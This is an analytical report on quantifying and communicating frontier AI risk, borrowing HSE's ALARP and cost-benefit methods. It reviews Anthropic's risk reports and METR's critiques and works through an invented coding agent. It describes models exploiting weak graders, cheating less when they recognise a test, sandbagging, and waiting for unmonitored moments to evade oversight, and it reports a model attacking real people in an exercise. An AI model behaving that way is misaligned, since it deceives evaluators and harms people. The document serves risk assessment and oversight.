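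A small outside experiment shows how a developer could check whether telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

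This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a fall from 34% to 7% is large, and it casts doubt on Fable 5.2's good results elsewhere. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed grader but wasn't built as a trap. Peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has really improved only on traps it can recognise.

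Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. When Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's cybersecurity exercise in July, it had reason to consider whether its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the exercise and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems.

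The AISI researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident supports this, because the people the model attacked were real. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be the cause. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

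### Correcting a rate for suspicion

Let s be the share of test tasks in which the model suspects a test, and f its misbehaviour rate under suspicion as a fraction of its rate without it. If customers' tasks never arouse suspicion, then:

rate in use = measured rate ÷ (1 − s × (1 − f))

In peralice's experiment f was about 0.2 for Fable 5.2 (7 ÷ 34) and 0.93 for Fable 5.1. The invented agent had a measured rate of 0.01%, or 100 events a day, and different assumptions about s and f change that a great deal:

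| Assumption about the test | Events a day | Serious losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion has no effect | 100 | 0.66 |
| The agent suspects a test in 43% of tasks and then never misbehaves | 175 | 1.2 |
| It suspects a test in every task and then misbehaves a fifth as often | 500 | 3.3 |
| It suspects a test in 96% of tasks and then never misbehaves | 2,500 | 17 |

In the last row, only 1,200 of the 30,000 tasks are evidence of the agent's ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound rises to about 6,500 events a day. This is an extreme case, because AISI's 96% came from an alignment evaluation and ordinary coding tasks should look less like a test. But even in the second row, the best estimate rises above the developer's limit of one loss a year, and the spread between the rows is wider than the whole range due to sampling error.

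A limited release would quickly narrow the uncertainty. In the trial on 1% of traffic, the agent would produce about one event a day if suspicion had no effect and 25 a day in the extreme case. The developer could tell those rates apart on the first day, but would need a couple of weeks to tell one event a day from 1.75. A trial doesn't help when even a single instance of the harm would be unacceptable, so for those harms the rating itself has to account for the doubt about behaviour.

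### Anthropic's rating in February 2026

Anthropic has published more of this reasoning than most developers. Its February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the current version of its policy, covers four categories of catastrophic risk. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". It defines sabotage as an AI model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, for example by altering the results of safety research.

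Anthropic's argument about the main model, Claude Opus 4.6, rests on four claims. The first is that earlier models and Anthropic's training methods give little reason to expect dangerous goals. The second is that the alignment assessment found no such goals, and the third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment. The fourth is that the model has limited ability to reason in ways observers can't see or to complete long technical tasks. Anthropic then examines eight pathways to catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself outside the company's control. For each pathway, it lists mitigating factors and rates them weak, moderate or strong.

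The marks help a critic find the pathways with the weakest protection. But there is no rule for combining them, so a reader can't tell whether two moderate factors amount to a strong one, or how many strong factors make a risk "very low". Several factors may also depend on the same evidence. If the alignment assessment is wrong, for example, every factor that relies on it weakens.

Anthropic is more precise about severity. It prioritises sabotage that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more. It attaches no probability to "very low". Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe were 10% without sabotage and 15% with it. A 1% chance of sabotage would then add 1 in 2,000 to the chance of catastrophe, while a one-in-a-million chance would add 1 in 20 million. Someone could reasonably call either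 chance of sabotage "very low", though one is 10,000 times the other.

The phrase "very low" has also covered risks that Anthropic considered different. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can learn from the comparison that the risk had grown while remaining "very low", but nobody had stated the limits of that category.

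### Sixteen employees and a 50% answer

The February report also rated the risk from automated research and development "very low". This is the risk that AI could speed up technical progress, especially in AI itself, so much that it upsets the balance of power or leaves people unable to keep control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating such work. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show the model's limits.

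*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examines a survey of Anthropic employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so the survey could not distinguish a very low probability from one just under 50%.

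Five of the sixteen participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that these participants had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR considered the statement inaccurate. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it received only summaries of the conversations. It objected that Anthropic could have biased the result by following up only on answers that implied more risk. It said the survey's title and a heading that referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" could also have biased the result.

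METR treated the small sample as a minor problem and the coarse answers as a significant one, which seems right. The 16 answers are opinions about one fact, so they are not 16 independent trials. Asking 1,600 employees would measure average opinion more accurately, but they could all be wrong in the same way. METR's experiments on programmers had made it sceptical that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

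METR also found a gap in the list of dangers. Anthropic's argument ruled out full automation of AI research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. Most of the same risks would follow.

Despite this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months with no credible claim that it had automated any dangerous field. If METR had seen only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. The rating turned out to be well founded, but much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February.

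METR recommended adding an answer such as "less than 1%", or letting employees write in any percentage. Either would have cost almost nothing.

### The August report's three kinds of misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August takes a more formal approach. It covers models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called "Model 2", which Anthropic did not plan to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic keeps the eight pathways, and divides the misalignment that could lead down them into three kinds:

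- known misalignment, which people have already seen in the models;
- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would affect behaviour across a wide range of situations but has escaped notice;
- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular situations.

For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = probability of the misalignment × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × share of that harm left unmitigated

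Anthropic supports the terms with numbered claims, which amount to the following ratings:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low for probability and harm together (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

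Two further claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so little risk lies outside the eight pathways. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

This improves on the February format because it shows where each part of the argument is vulnerable. For known misalignment, the probability is high, so the low rating depends on modest harm and good safeguards. For pervasive misalignment, the harm has no rating and the safeguards are only somewhat reliable, so the argument depends almost entirely on the misalignment being very improbable.

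Claim 7 is the hardest to support. Its main evidence is that Anthropic's staff thought carefully about how misalignment might cause a catastrophe and found no other serious pathway. The value of this evidence depends on who searched and how. A developer could strengthen such a claim by asking outsiders to list possible pathways before seeing the company's list, then publishing any the company had missed.

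### What fails if models can act covertly

Most of the table depends on Claim 1, which the table does not include. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. If this is true, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but otherwise a dangerous model could produce the same results.

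Claim 3 shows the dependence most clearly. Anthropic supports it with four arguments. First, earlier models that it trained in similar ways showed no severe pervasive misalignment. Second, when researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. Third, the new models' training was somewhat unlikely to have produced the problem undetected. Fourth, the alignment assessment did not find it. Anthropic's verdicts on each argument range from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely", and it combines them into "very unlikely". It became less confident in the second argument, that such misalignment is easy to notice, after the incident in which OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

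Several moderate arguments can together justify a strong conclusion if they could fail separately. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of severe misalignment is 10% before anyone looks at the evidence. Testing then produces three reassuring findings, each of which would turn up a quarter of the time if the model were misaligned and always if it were not. If the findings are independent, together they cut the 10% to about 0.17%. But if there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide from all three checks, the result is about 1.3%, seven times higher. A hundred more findings of the same sort would hardly lower it, because the remaining doubt is almost entirely about concealment. A model's ability to hide misalignment could therefore undermine all the findings at once, a common-cause failure like the one the shared list created in the agent's safeguards.

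Claim 5, that safeguards would probably prevent the harm, has a different weakness, because a model might be able to tell when it is monitored. For most threats from Anthropic's internal use of its models, the argument is that a misaligned model would try repeatedly, some attempts would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then act. If monitors caught 10% of attempts, the chance of catching at least one in 30 would be about 96% (1 − 0.9^30). A model that could recognise monitored situations might wait for an unmonitored one, and the 96% would no longer apply.

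Claim 4 has some support that doesn't depend on a clean record. Anthropic argues that causing a catastrophe through one of the pathways would require a model to get many difficult things right, and that current models aren't capable enough. This argument holds even if a model has harmful goals, but it would fail if the model had been sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability) in capability tests.

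Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It lists four limitations: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The first has since become more of a concern, because AISI reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Those findings also cover newer models and don't refute a claim about July's models, but anyone who reuses the August argument for a later model would have to establish Claim 1 again.

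### From "very low" to "low"

In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a news story carried by Webull, the company said that its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", and that it chose the higher rating because it was less certain of them.

There is a sound mathematical reason for letting doubt raise a rating. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explained it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which deals with very small estimates of very large risks. An estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability has two parts:

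P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, but has a 5% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is about 6 in 100,000. More than four fifths of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so refining the original estimate would make little difference.

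Raising the rating was therefore defensible, but it now combines the size of the risk and the company's confidence in one word. A reader who saw only "low" could not tell whether Anthropic had found its models more dangerous or now trusted its evidence less. The February report stated the two separately for one category, describing the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The same wording would have suited misalignment in August.

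METR's reviews of the August report follow the pattern of its earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review for METR, based only on Anthropic's internal version. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

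In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An early-warning threshold is meant to prompt a response before the risk becomes high, so a developer that misses one may lose time to respond, even if it correctly judged the risk to be low at that point.

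### Words, ranges and conditions

Undefined words for probability have long been a problem in intelligence work. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent of the CIA described a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the people who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

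British intelligence analysts now use a probability yardstick that ties each phrase to a range:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

On the yardstick, the invented agent's 48% chance of at least one loss in a year is a "realistic possibility", and the 82% chance at the test's upper bound is "highly likely". Customers would get a different impression if the developer described the same risk as "low".

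The yardstick is too coarse at low probabilities to describe the risk of catastrophes. "Remote chance" covers everything from 5% down to zero, while on HSE's line for large accidents, the limit for a disaster that kills 5,000 people is 1 in 500,000 a year. METR's suggested survey answer of "less than 1%" has the same problem. Developers need a scale that keeps going down in factors of ten, with phrases for 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. Where they can't tell which step applies, they should give the whole range they consider plausible.

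Each form of words leaves something out, so a developer will usually need more than one:

| Form | Example for the invented agent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined word | "The risk of data loss is low" | Readers supply their own meaning |
| Word tied to a range | "A loss this year is a realistic possibility (40–50%)" | Hides how good the evidence is |
| Interval | "Between 27 and 258 events a day" | Usually covers sampling error alone |
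| Separate confidence rating | "0.66 losses a year, with low confidence, because the agent may have recognised the test" | "Low confidence" needs a definition too |
| Condition for changing the rating | "We will withdraw this estimate if the trial shows more than 31 events in four weeks" | Only covers events the developer can observe |

METR's reviews offer a good model for a confidence rating. In its February review, METR scored each major claim separately for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agreed. It gave the claim that the risk was very low "significant issue(s)" for rigour but "agree" for the conclusion, a difference that a single grade would have hidden.

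The condition in the last row follows from figures already given. The developer's limit of one loss a year allows about 151 events a day at full scale. Four weeks at 1% of traffic is 280,000 tasks. If those tasks produce 31 events or fewer, the 95% upper bound on the full-scale rate is just below 151 a day. If the true rate is the estimated 100 a day, the agent has about a three in four chance of passing. Stating the condition beforehand also makes it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result.

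Conditions are harder to write for severe misalignment because nobody can wait for it to happen. A developer can instead name evidence that would undermine a claim. For Claim 1, that might be a model completing a planted act of sabotage undetected under full monitoring, or finishing long tasks with nothing in its visible reasoning to indicate how. In a mild example from Anthropic's February report, the company's later reports would have to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but the rating would not have to change.

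### How HSE proceeds without good estimates

When the evidence can't support a probability, HSE changes how it assesses the risk. If the likelihood is very uncertain, it gives more weight to the consequences, but this works only if they are well understood. If the consequences are unclear, it draws on experience with hazards of the same general type. If both are uncertain, assessors work through credible scenarios of what might happen. HSE also expects assessors to check whether their conclusions hold under different assumptions.

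HSE invokes the precautionary principle only when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and the science is too uncertain to assess the risk with confidence. The reason can come from evidence or from a plausible account of the cause, but being able to imagine a danger is not enough. When both conditions are met, HSE does not accept lack of proof as an excuse for inaction.

Misalignment in frontier models meets both conditions. The July incident and others like it are evidence that models sometimes act against real people's interests, and the eight pathways are plausible accounts of how this could become catastrophic. As for the science, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether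 the alignment benchmark results companies report only show that training taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Under HSE's approach, a developer should therefore assume that severe misalignment is possible and ask whether its safeguards would contain it. Claim 6 of Anthropic's August report addresses that question, and Anthropic rates the claim as only "somewhat likely" to hold.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

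The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, thinks that developers claim far more confidence than anyone could justify. Barnett and Thiergart, then at MIRI, made a technical version of this argument in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024). They argued that a test can show that a model is able to do something but not that it is unable, because better prompts or tools might reveal the ability. They also argued that tests can't reliably assess the risks from autonomous systems, and concluded that developers should not use them as their main way of ensuring safety.

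In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares compare the present understanding of AI to alchemy. They argue that methods developed on systems too weak to overpower humanity may fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and that there will be no second attempt. If they are right, experience with harmless models is a poor basis for calling the risk from a more capable one "very low".

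The best reply is that Anthropic's ratings cover only named models over a limited period, and rest partly on what those models can't yet do. Anthropic could judge that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe without a theory of how to align a superintelligence, just as a doctor can judge that a patient doesn't have a disease without having a cure for it. METR, which had its own evidence and was willing to criticise Anthropic's argument, reached the same conclusion about that model.

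This reply is convincing for models that clearly lack the ability to escape oversight, but less so as that ability grows. MIRI and Anthropic therefore disagree less about Opus 4.6 than about how long such arguments will keep working and whether developers would notice when they stopped. Anthropic became less confident between February and August, which suggests that the arguments may not work for long. A developer can take this concern seriously without accepting MIRI's conclusion by giving every rating an expiry date and a list of the models it covers, so that no unassessed model inherits a "very low" rating by default.

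## Showing that further measures are not reasonably practicable

A developer that has estimated its residual risk, and stated how uncertain the estimate is, still has to explain why it did not reduce the risk further. A demonstration that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is a written argument that the duty holder has applied the gross disproportion test to every measure available to it. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* directs inspectors to detailed ALARP guidance when work is unusual and has no established good practice, or when it could cause a disaster, and frontier AI can meet both conditions.

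### The demonstration step by step

HSE and the industries it regulates follow much the same order:

1. Confirm that the risk is below the limit. In guidance for chemical sites that it has since withdrawn, HSE expected operators to reduce a risk above the limit almost regardless of cost, and gave cost-benefit analysis no role there.
2. Apply good practice. A duty holder can't use a cost calculation to escape it.
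3. List every further measure. For an AI developer, the list should include delaying the release, restricting it to fewer customers, and not deploying at all.
4. Estimate the risk that each measure would remove and what it would cost, starting from the same baseline each time.
5. Adopt each measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's guide *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, applies this to combinations of measures too.
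6. Record the rejected measures and the reasons, and review them when costs, technology or knowledge of the risk change.

Recording the decision matters as much as the calculation behind it. Drawing on their work advising chemical companies, Rushton and Finch (2018) say in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* that the record should set out its scope, the existing safeguards, any gaps from good practice, the risk before further measures, and the decision on each candidate measure, with a date and a responsible person. They also point out that the *Edwards* judgment requires the weighing to be done before the accident. On a strict reading, a company can't defend itself with reasons it worked out afterwards.

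Rushton and Finch describe a safety report that went only to the company's safety manager and the control room. They ask how the directors, who were supposed to have accepted the risk, could have known what was in the report. An AI developer should likewise be able to name the executive who read the list of rejected measures and agreed to it.

### Which costs count

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft for inspectors, lets a duty holder count the cost of installing, operating and maintaining a measure, training staff to use it, and shutting down the plant solely to put it in place. The duty holder can also count continuing losses, such as those from slower production, but must subtract any savings, such as lower running costs or avoided damage to its own equipment. It can't count the cost of a deluxe version of a measure when a plain one would do.

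Lost production counts only if the duty holder can't recover it. Oil that stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform can still be sold later, so the duty holder may count interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs, but not the value of the oil. If lost production is the main reason for refusing a measure, the duty holder must also show that the measure would still not be reasonably practicable if the work were done during planned maintenance.

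Costs that fall on other people don't count. For example, under *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA) in support of safety-related investment* (2016), from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, a train company may include the compensation it pays to passengers but not the inconvenience they suffer. ORR also lets the company include interest on borrowed money and an allowance for optimism bias, the tendency of projects to cost more than their planners expect.

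HSE, like ONR, ignores a duty holder's ability to pay, according to slides from the Ministry of Defence (2019). The test compares the sacrifice with the risk, and a company's lack of money does not reduce the risk to the people it endangers. Likewise, a rich developer does not have to adopt a grossly disproportionate measure just because it can afford to.

### Putting a value on deaths and injuries

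HSE gives each kind of harm a price so that harm can be compared with money. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, values a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1.69 million of this is the human cost, and the rest covers lost output, insurance, health care and administration. An injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more averages £45,600.

British officials have traditionally derived values like the human part from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not from a judgement of what a person is worth. If each of 100,000 people would pay £17 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £1.7 million to prevent one expected death.

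The benefits of a measure include every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community, even from accidents that the measure was not designed to prevent. They also include avoided evacuations and clean-up. HSE discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but future health and safety benefits at only 1.5%, because it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. A cost of £1 million 20 years from now therefore counts as about £500,000 today, while a safety benefit of £1 million counts as about £740,000. Together, the two rates favour measures whose safety benefits come later.

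HSE's draft checklist works through the case of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 240, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. HSE multiplies the number of casualties by the value of each, the yearly chance and the 25 years:

| Harm | Number | Value of each | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
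| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

Eliminating the risk of explosion is therefore worth £8,200. Because the consequences are so severe, HSE multiplies this by a disproportion factor of 10 and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £82,000. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, and a company would have to justify using a lower one.

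The draft uses 2003 values and ignores inflation and discounting. At HSE's current value for a death, the 20 deaths alone would come to £11,320. The total is still small for a disaster of that size because the explosion is so improbable. HSE considers £1 million obviously proportionate for preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people. With the same yearly chance and lifetime, preventing those deaths would be worth only about £85,000, and even a factor of 10 would not raise that to £1 million. HSE must therefore be assuming a more likely explosion or giving weight to something besides expected deaths.

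### Where factors of 2 to 10 come from

The usual disproportion factors come from evidence that HSE gave in the 1980s to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For members of the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE's nuclear inspectors took these figures as their starting point, and its inspectors of other hazardous installations adopted similar ones.

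HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. For hazardous installations, HSE starts from a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, where a risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the upper limit. Inspectors use professional judgement between those points. HSE adds that, given the uncertainty, a factor of 2 may not differ significantly from 1.

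Industries have settled on their own values for the factor. The pipeline operators' association UKOPA recommends 10 in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), unless a member already has its own figure. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), a guide for the process industries, recommends 5. Slides from a UKOPA meeting (2006) describe the factor as rarely more than about 30. Because the values vary so widely, a developer that reports using a factor of 3 should also explain why it chose that number.

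### The cost test for the invented agent

Suppose the developer of the invented coding agent could hire reviewers to approve any deletion the agent attempts with a newly used credential. This would cost £6 million a year and halve the number of serious events, each of which costs £5 million. HSE publishes no value for lost data, so the developer has to estimate the £5 million itself. The estimate should cover everybody's losses, including those of the customer's clients, even if the developer's contracts cap the compensation it would owe.

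At the central estimate of 0.66 serious events a year, the reviewers would save about £1.6 million, and the cost is about 3.7 times the benefit. A factor of 3 excuses the developer from hiring them, but a factor of 10 does not. The answer also changes with the estimate:

| Estimate of the risk | Serious events a year | Yearly benefit of halving them | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
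|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from the test | 0.18 | £0.4 million | 13 | May refuse | May refuse |
| Central estimate | 0.66 | £1.6 million | 3.7 | May refuse | Must adopt |
| Upper bound from the test | 1.7 | £4.2 million | 1.4 | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| The agent always suspects a test and then misbehaves a fifth as often | 3.3 | £8.2 million | 0.7 | Must adopt | Must adopt |

With a factor of 3, the decision changes at 0.8 serious events a year, or about 120 attempts a day. The 30,000-task test could not distinguish 120 attempts a day from 100, so a refusal at this factor would depend on a difference that the developer hasn't measured.

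Under HSE's draft checklist, if an input could be wrong by some multiple and the duty holder has not used its extreme value, a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that multiple is not compelling evidence against the measure. Here the ratio of 3.7 is about 1.2 times the factor of 3, while the upper bound on misbehaviour is 2.6 times the central estimate, so the ratio is not compelling evidence.

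A factor of 3 is also hard to defend, because HSE's factor rises towards 10 as a risk approaches the limit, and the central estimate is already two thirds of the developer's limit of one serious event a year. At the upper bound, the agent exceeds the limit, so the developer would have to reduce the risk before applying any cost test. It should therefore hire the reviewers. They would cut the central estimate to 0.33 events a year and the upper bound to about 0.85, which is within the limit. If the agent behaves much better when it suspects a test, as in the last row, the figure would still be about 1.6, so the developer would also need the trial on 1% of traffic.

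The developer's record would also list the measures that it turned down. With two more invented measures, it might look like this:

| Measure | Serious events prevented | Yearly cost | Ratio at central estimate | Ratio at upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve deletions made with newly used credentials | Half | £6 million | 3.7 | 1.4 | Adopt |
| A person approves every use of a new credential | 90% | £100 million | 34 | 13 | Reject |
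| The developer does not release the agent | All | £300 million in lost profit | 91 | 35 | Reject |

Both rejections hold at a factor of 10, even at the upper bound. They are much more robust than a refusal to hire the reviewers would have been.

### Compute, delay and wrongful refusals

HSE's costing rules apply quite directly to AI, although nobody appears to have published an official version for AI developers. Computing power for a monitor is an operating cost, like electricity in a factory. Running the monitor on chips that would otherwise sit idle costs little more than the electricity they use, but if the developer could have rented those chips out, the lost rent is also a cost.

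The cost of a delay needs the same care as the cost of leaving oil in the ground, because postponed profit isn't always lost. Suppose a safeguard would postpone the invented agent's release by a month, and the agent earns £25 million a month in profit. If the developer will replace the agent on a fixed date, the delay costs the full £25 million. If it will sell the agent for a year regardless of the release date, the profit merely arrives a month late, which costs about £1.5 million at 6% interest. AI models go out of date quickly, so much of the postponed profit may be lost. But the developer should first show that it couldn't build the safeguard while other work on the release was under way.

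Lost usefulness is harder to account for, as when a safeguard blocks a harmless request (a wrongful refusal). By analogy with ORR's treatment of passengers, the developer may count lost sales and refunds, but not its customers' wasted time. This looks unfair to users and could push developers towards safeguards that are too strict. But it stops a developer from justifying its own savings by citing customer inconvenience that it would never have paid for.

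However, some wrongful refusals endanger people, and HSE treats added danger differently from inconvenience. For instance, replacing a chemical site's bulk tank with drums protects the neighbours but exposes the workers who change the drums. HSE subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefit, to the extent that the duty holder controls that risk. An AI developer should do the same if a safeguard stops a nurse from checking a dose. If the invented agent's reviewers delayed a backup job and a customer lost data as a result, that loss would reduce the safeguard's benefit. Developers therefore need to measure which requests their safeguards wrongly block, as well as how many.

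### Good practice when few standards exist

The second step of the demonstration is hard for AI developers because there is little recognised good practice to apply. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, count this among the most significant problems for AI safety cases. In other industries, engineers can derive safety requirements from regulations and established standards. Carmakers, for example, have an international standard that sets safety integrity levels, but frontier AI has no equivalent.

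Ordinary computer security nevertheless offers the strongest candidates. Its rules are to give each program only the access its task requires, make credentials expire, log their use and keep backups out of reach. These rules existed long before coding agents and are just as relevant to them. If HSE's approach applied, the invented developer could not use a cost calculation to justify ignoring them.

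The safety margins in the European Union's code of practice have official backing, though not from a British regulator. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to test safeguards together as well as separately carries less weight because it comes from an industry body. OpenAI's automatic pause when a model reaches the internet is only one company's practice, but it belongs on other developers' lists of further measures. The 61508 Association warns that today's best practice tends to soon become the expected standard.

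### Why "no further improvement found" is not a stopping rule

A developer that reports finding nothing more to do may have run out of worthwhile measures, or it may not have looked very hard. In guidance for chemical sites that it has since withdrawn, HSE observed that only in a minority of cases could an operator do nothing more short of shutting the plant. An AI developer can nearly always add a reviewer, narrow the agent's permissions or release it to fewer customers. A developer that reports finding nothing has therefore usually found only measures it was unwilling to take, and it should name them and give their costs.

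HSE accepts an empty list only when neither its inspectors nor the operator can identify a further measure that looks reasonable. It then treats the risk as ALARP. But the inspectors search independently of the operator, and HSE commissioned databases of possible measures and their costs to help them with chemical sites. AI developers have no inspector who does this, but they could partly make up for that by asking outside engineers to compile an independent list of possible measures.

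The 61508 Association also asks what happens if nobody can think of a further measure. It suggests calculating the benefit of removing the whole risk, which is the most any measure could be worth. Once the invented developer has hired its reviewers, removing the remaining risk would be worth about £1.6 million a year at the central estimate. With a factor of 10, the developer can reject any measure that costs more than about £16 million a year, or £42 million at the upper bound, without studying how well it works, but it has to keep looking for cheaper ones.

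This ceiling gives the developer a stopping rule. If the remaining risk were worth £500 a year, even a perfect safeguard would justify spending only £5,000 a year. Searching for one would soon cost more than that, so the developer could stop. It would still have to repeat the check as prices fall and new techniques appear, since Rushton and Finch read the duty as requiring continual scanning for improvements.

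### Inflated costs and calculations run backwards

The duty holder usually supplies the cost figures and has an obvious interest in high ones. It can inflate a cost by pricing only the most elaborate version of a measure. Suppose the invented developer could have its reviewers check only deletions of data that appears to have no backup. This would cost £2 million a year and prevent 40% of serious events. The ratio of cost to benefit would be about 1.5, too low to justify rejecting the measure even with a factor of 3. A developer that priced only the £6 million version could have used that factor to reject reviewers altogether.

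The developer could also game the test by splitting the measure. After adopting the £2 million version, it might argue that the full version costs another £4 million and prevents only another 10% of events. The ratio for that step is about 12, high enough to refuse it at a factor of 10. HSE prevents this by comparing every option with the same baseline, and it won't accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. Without this rule, a duty holder could divide any measure until the last part looked like poor value. An economist could fairly object that the last £4 million would do more good elsewhere.

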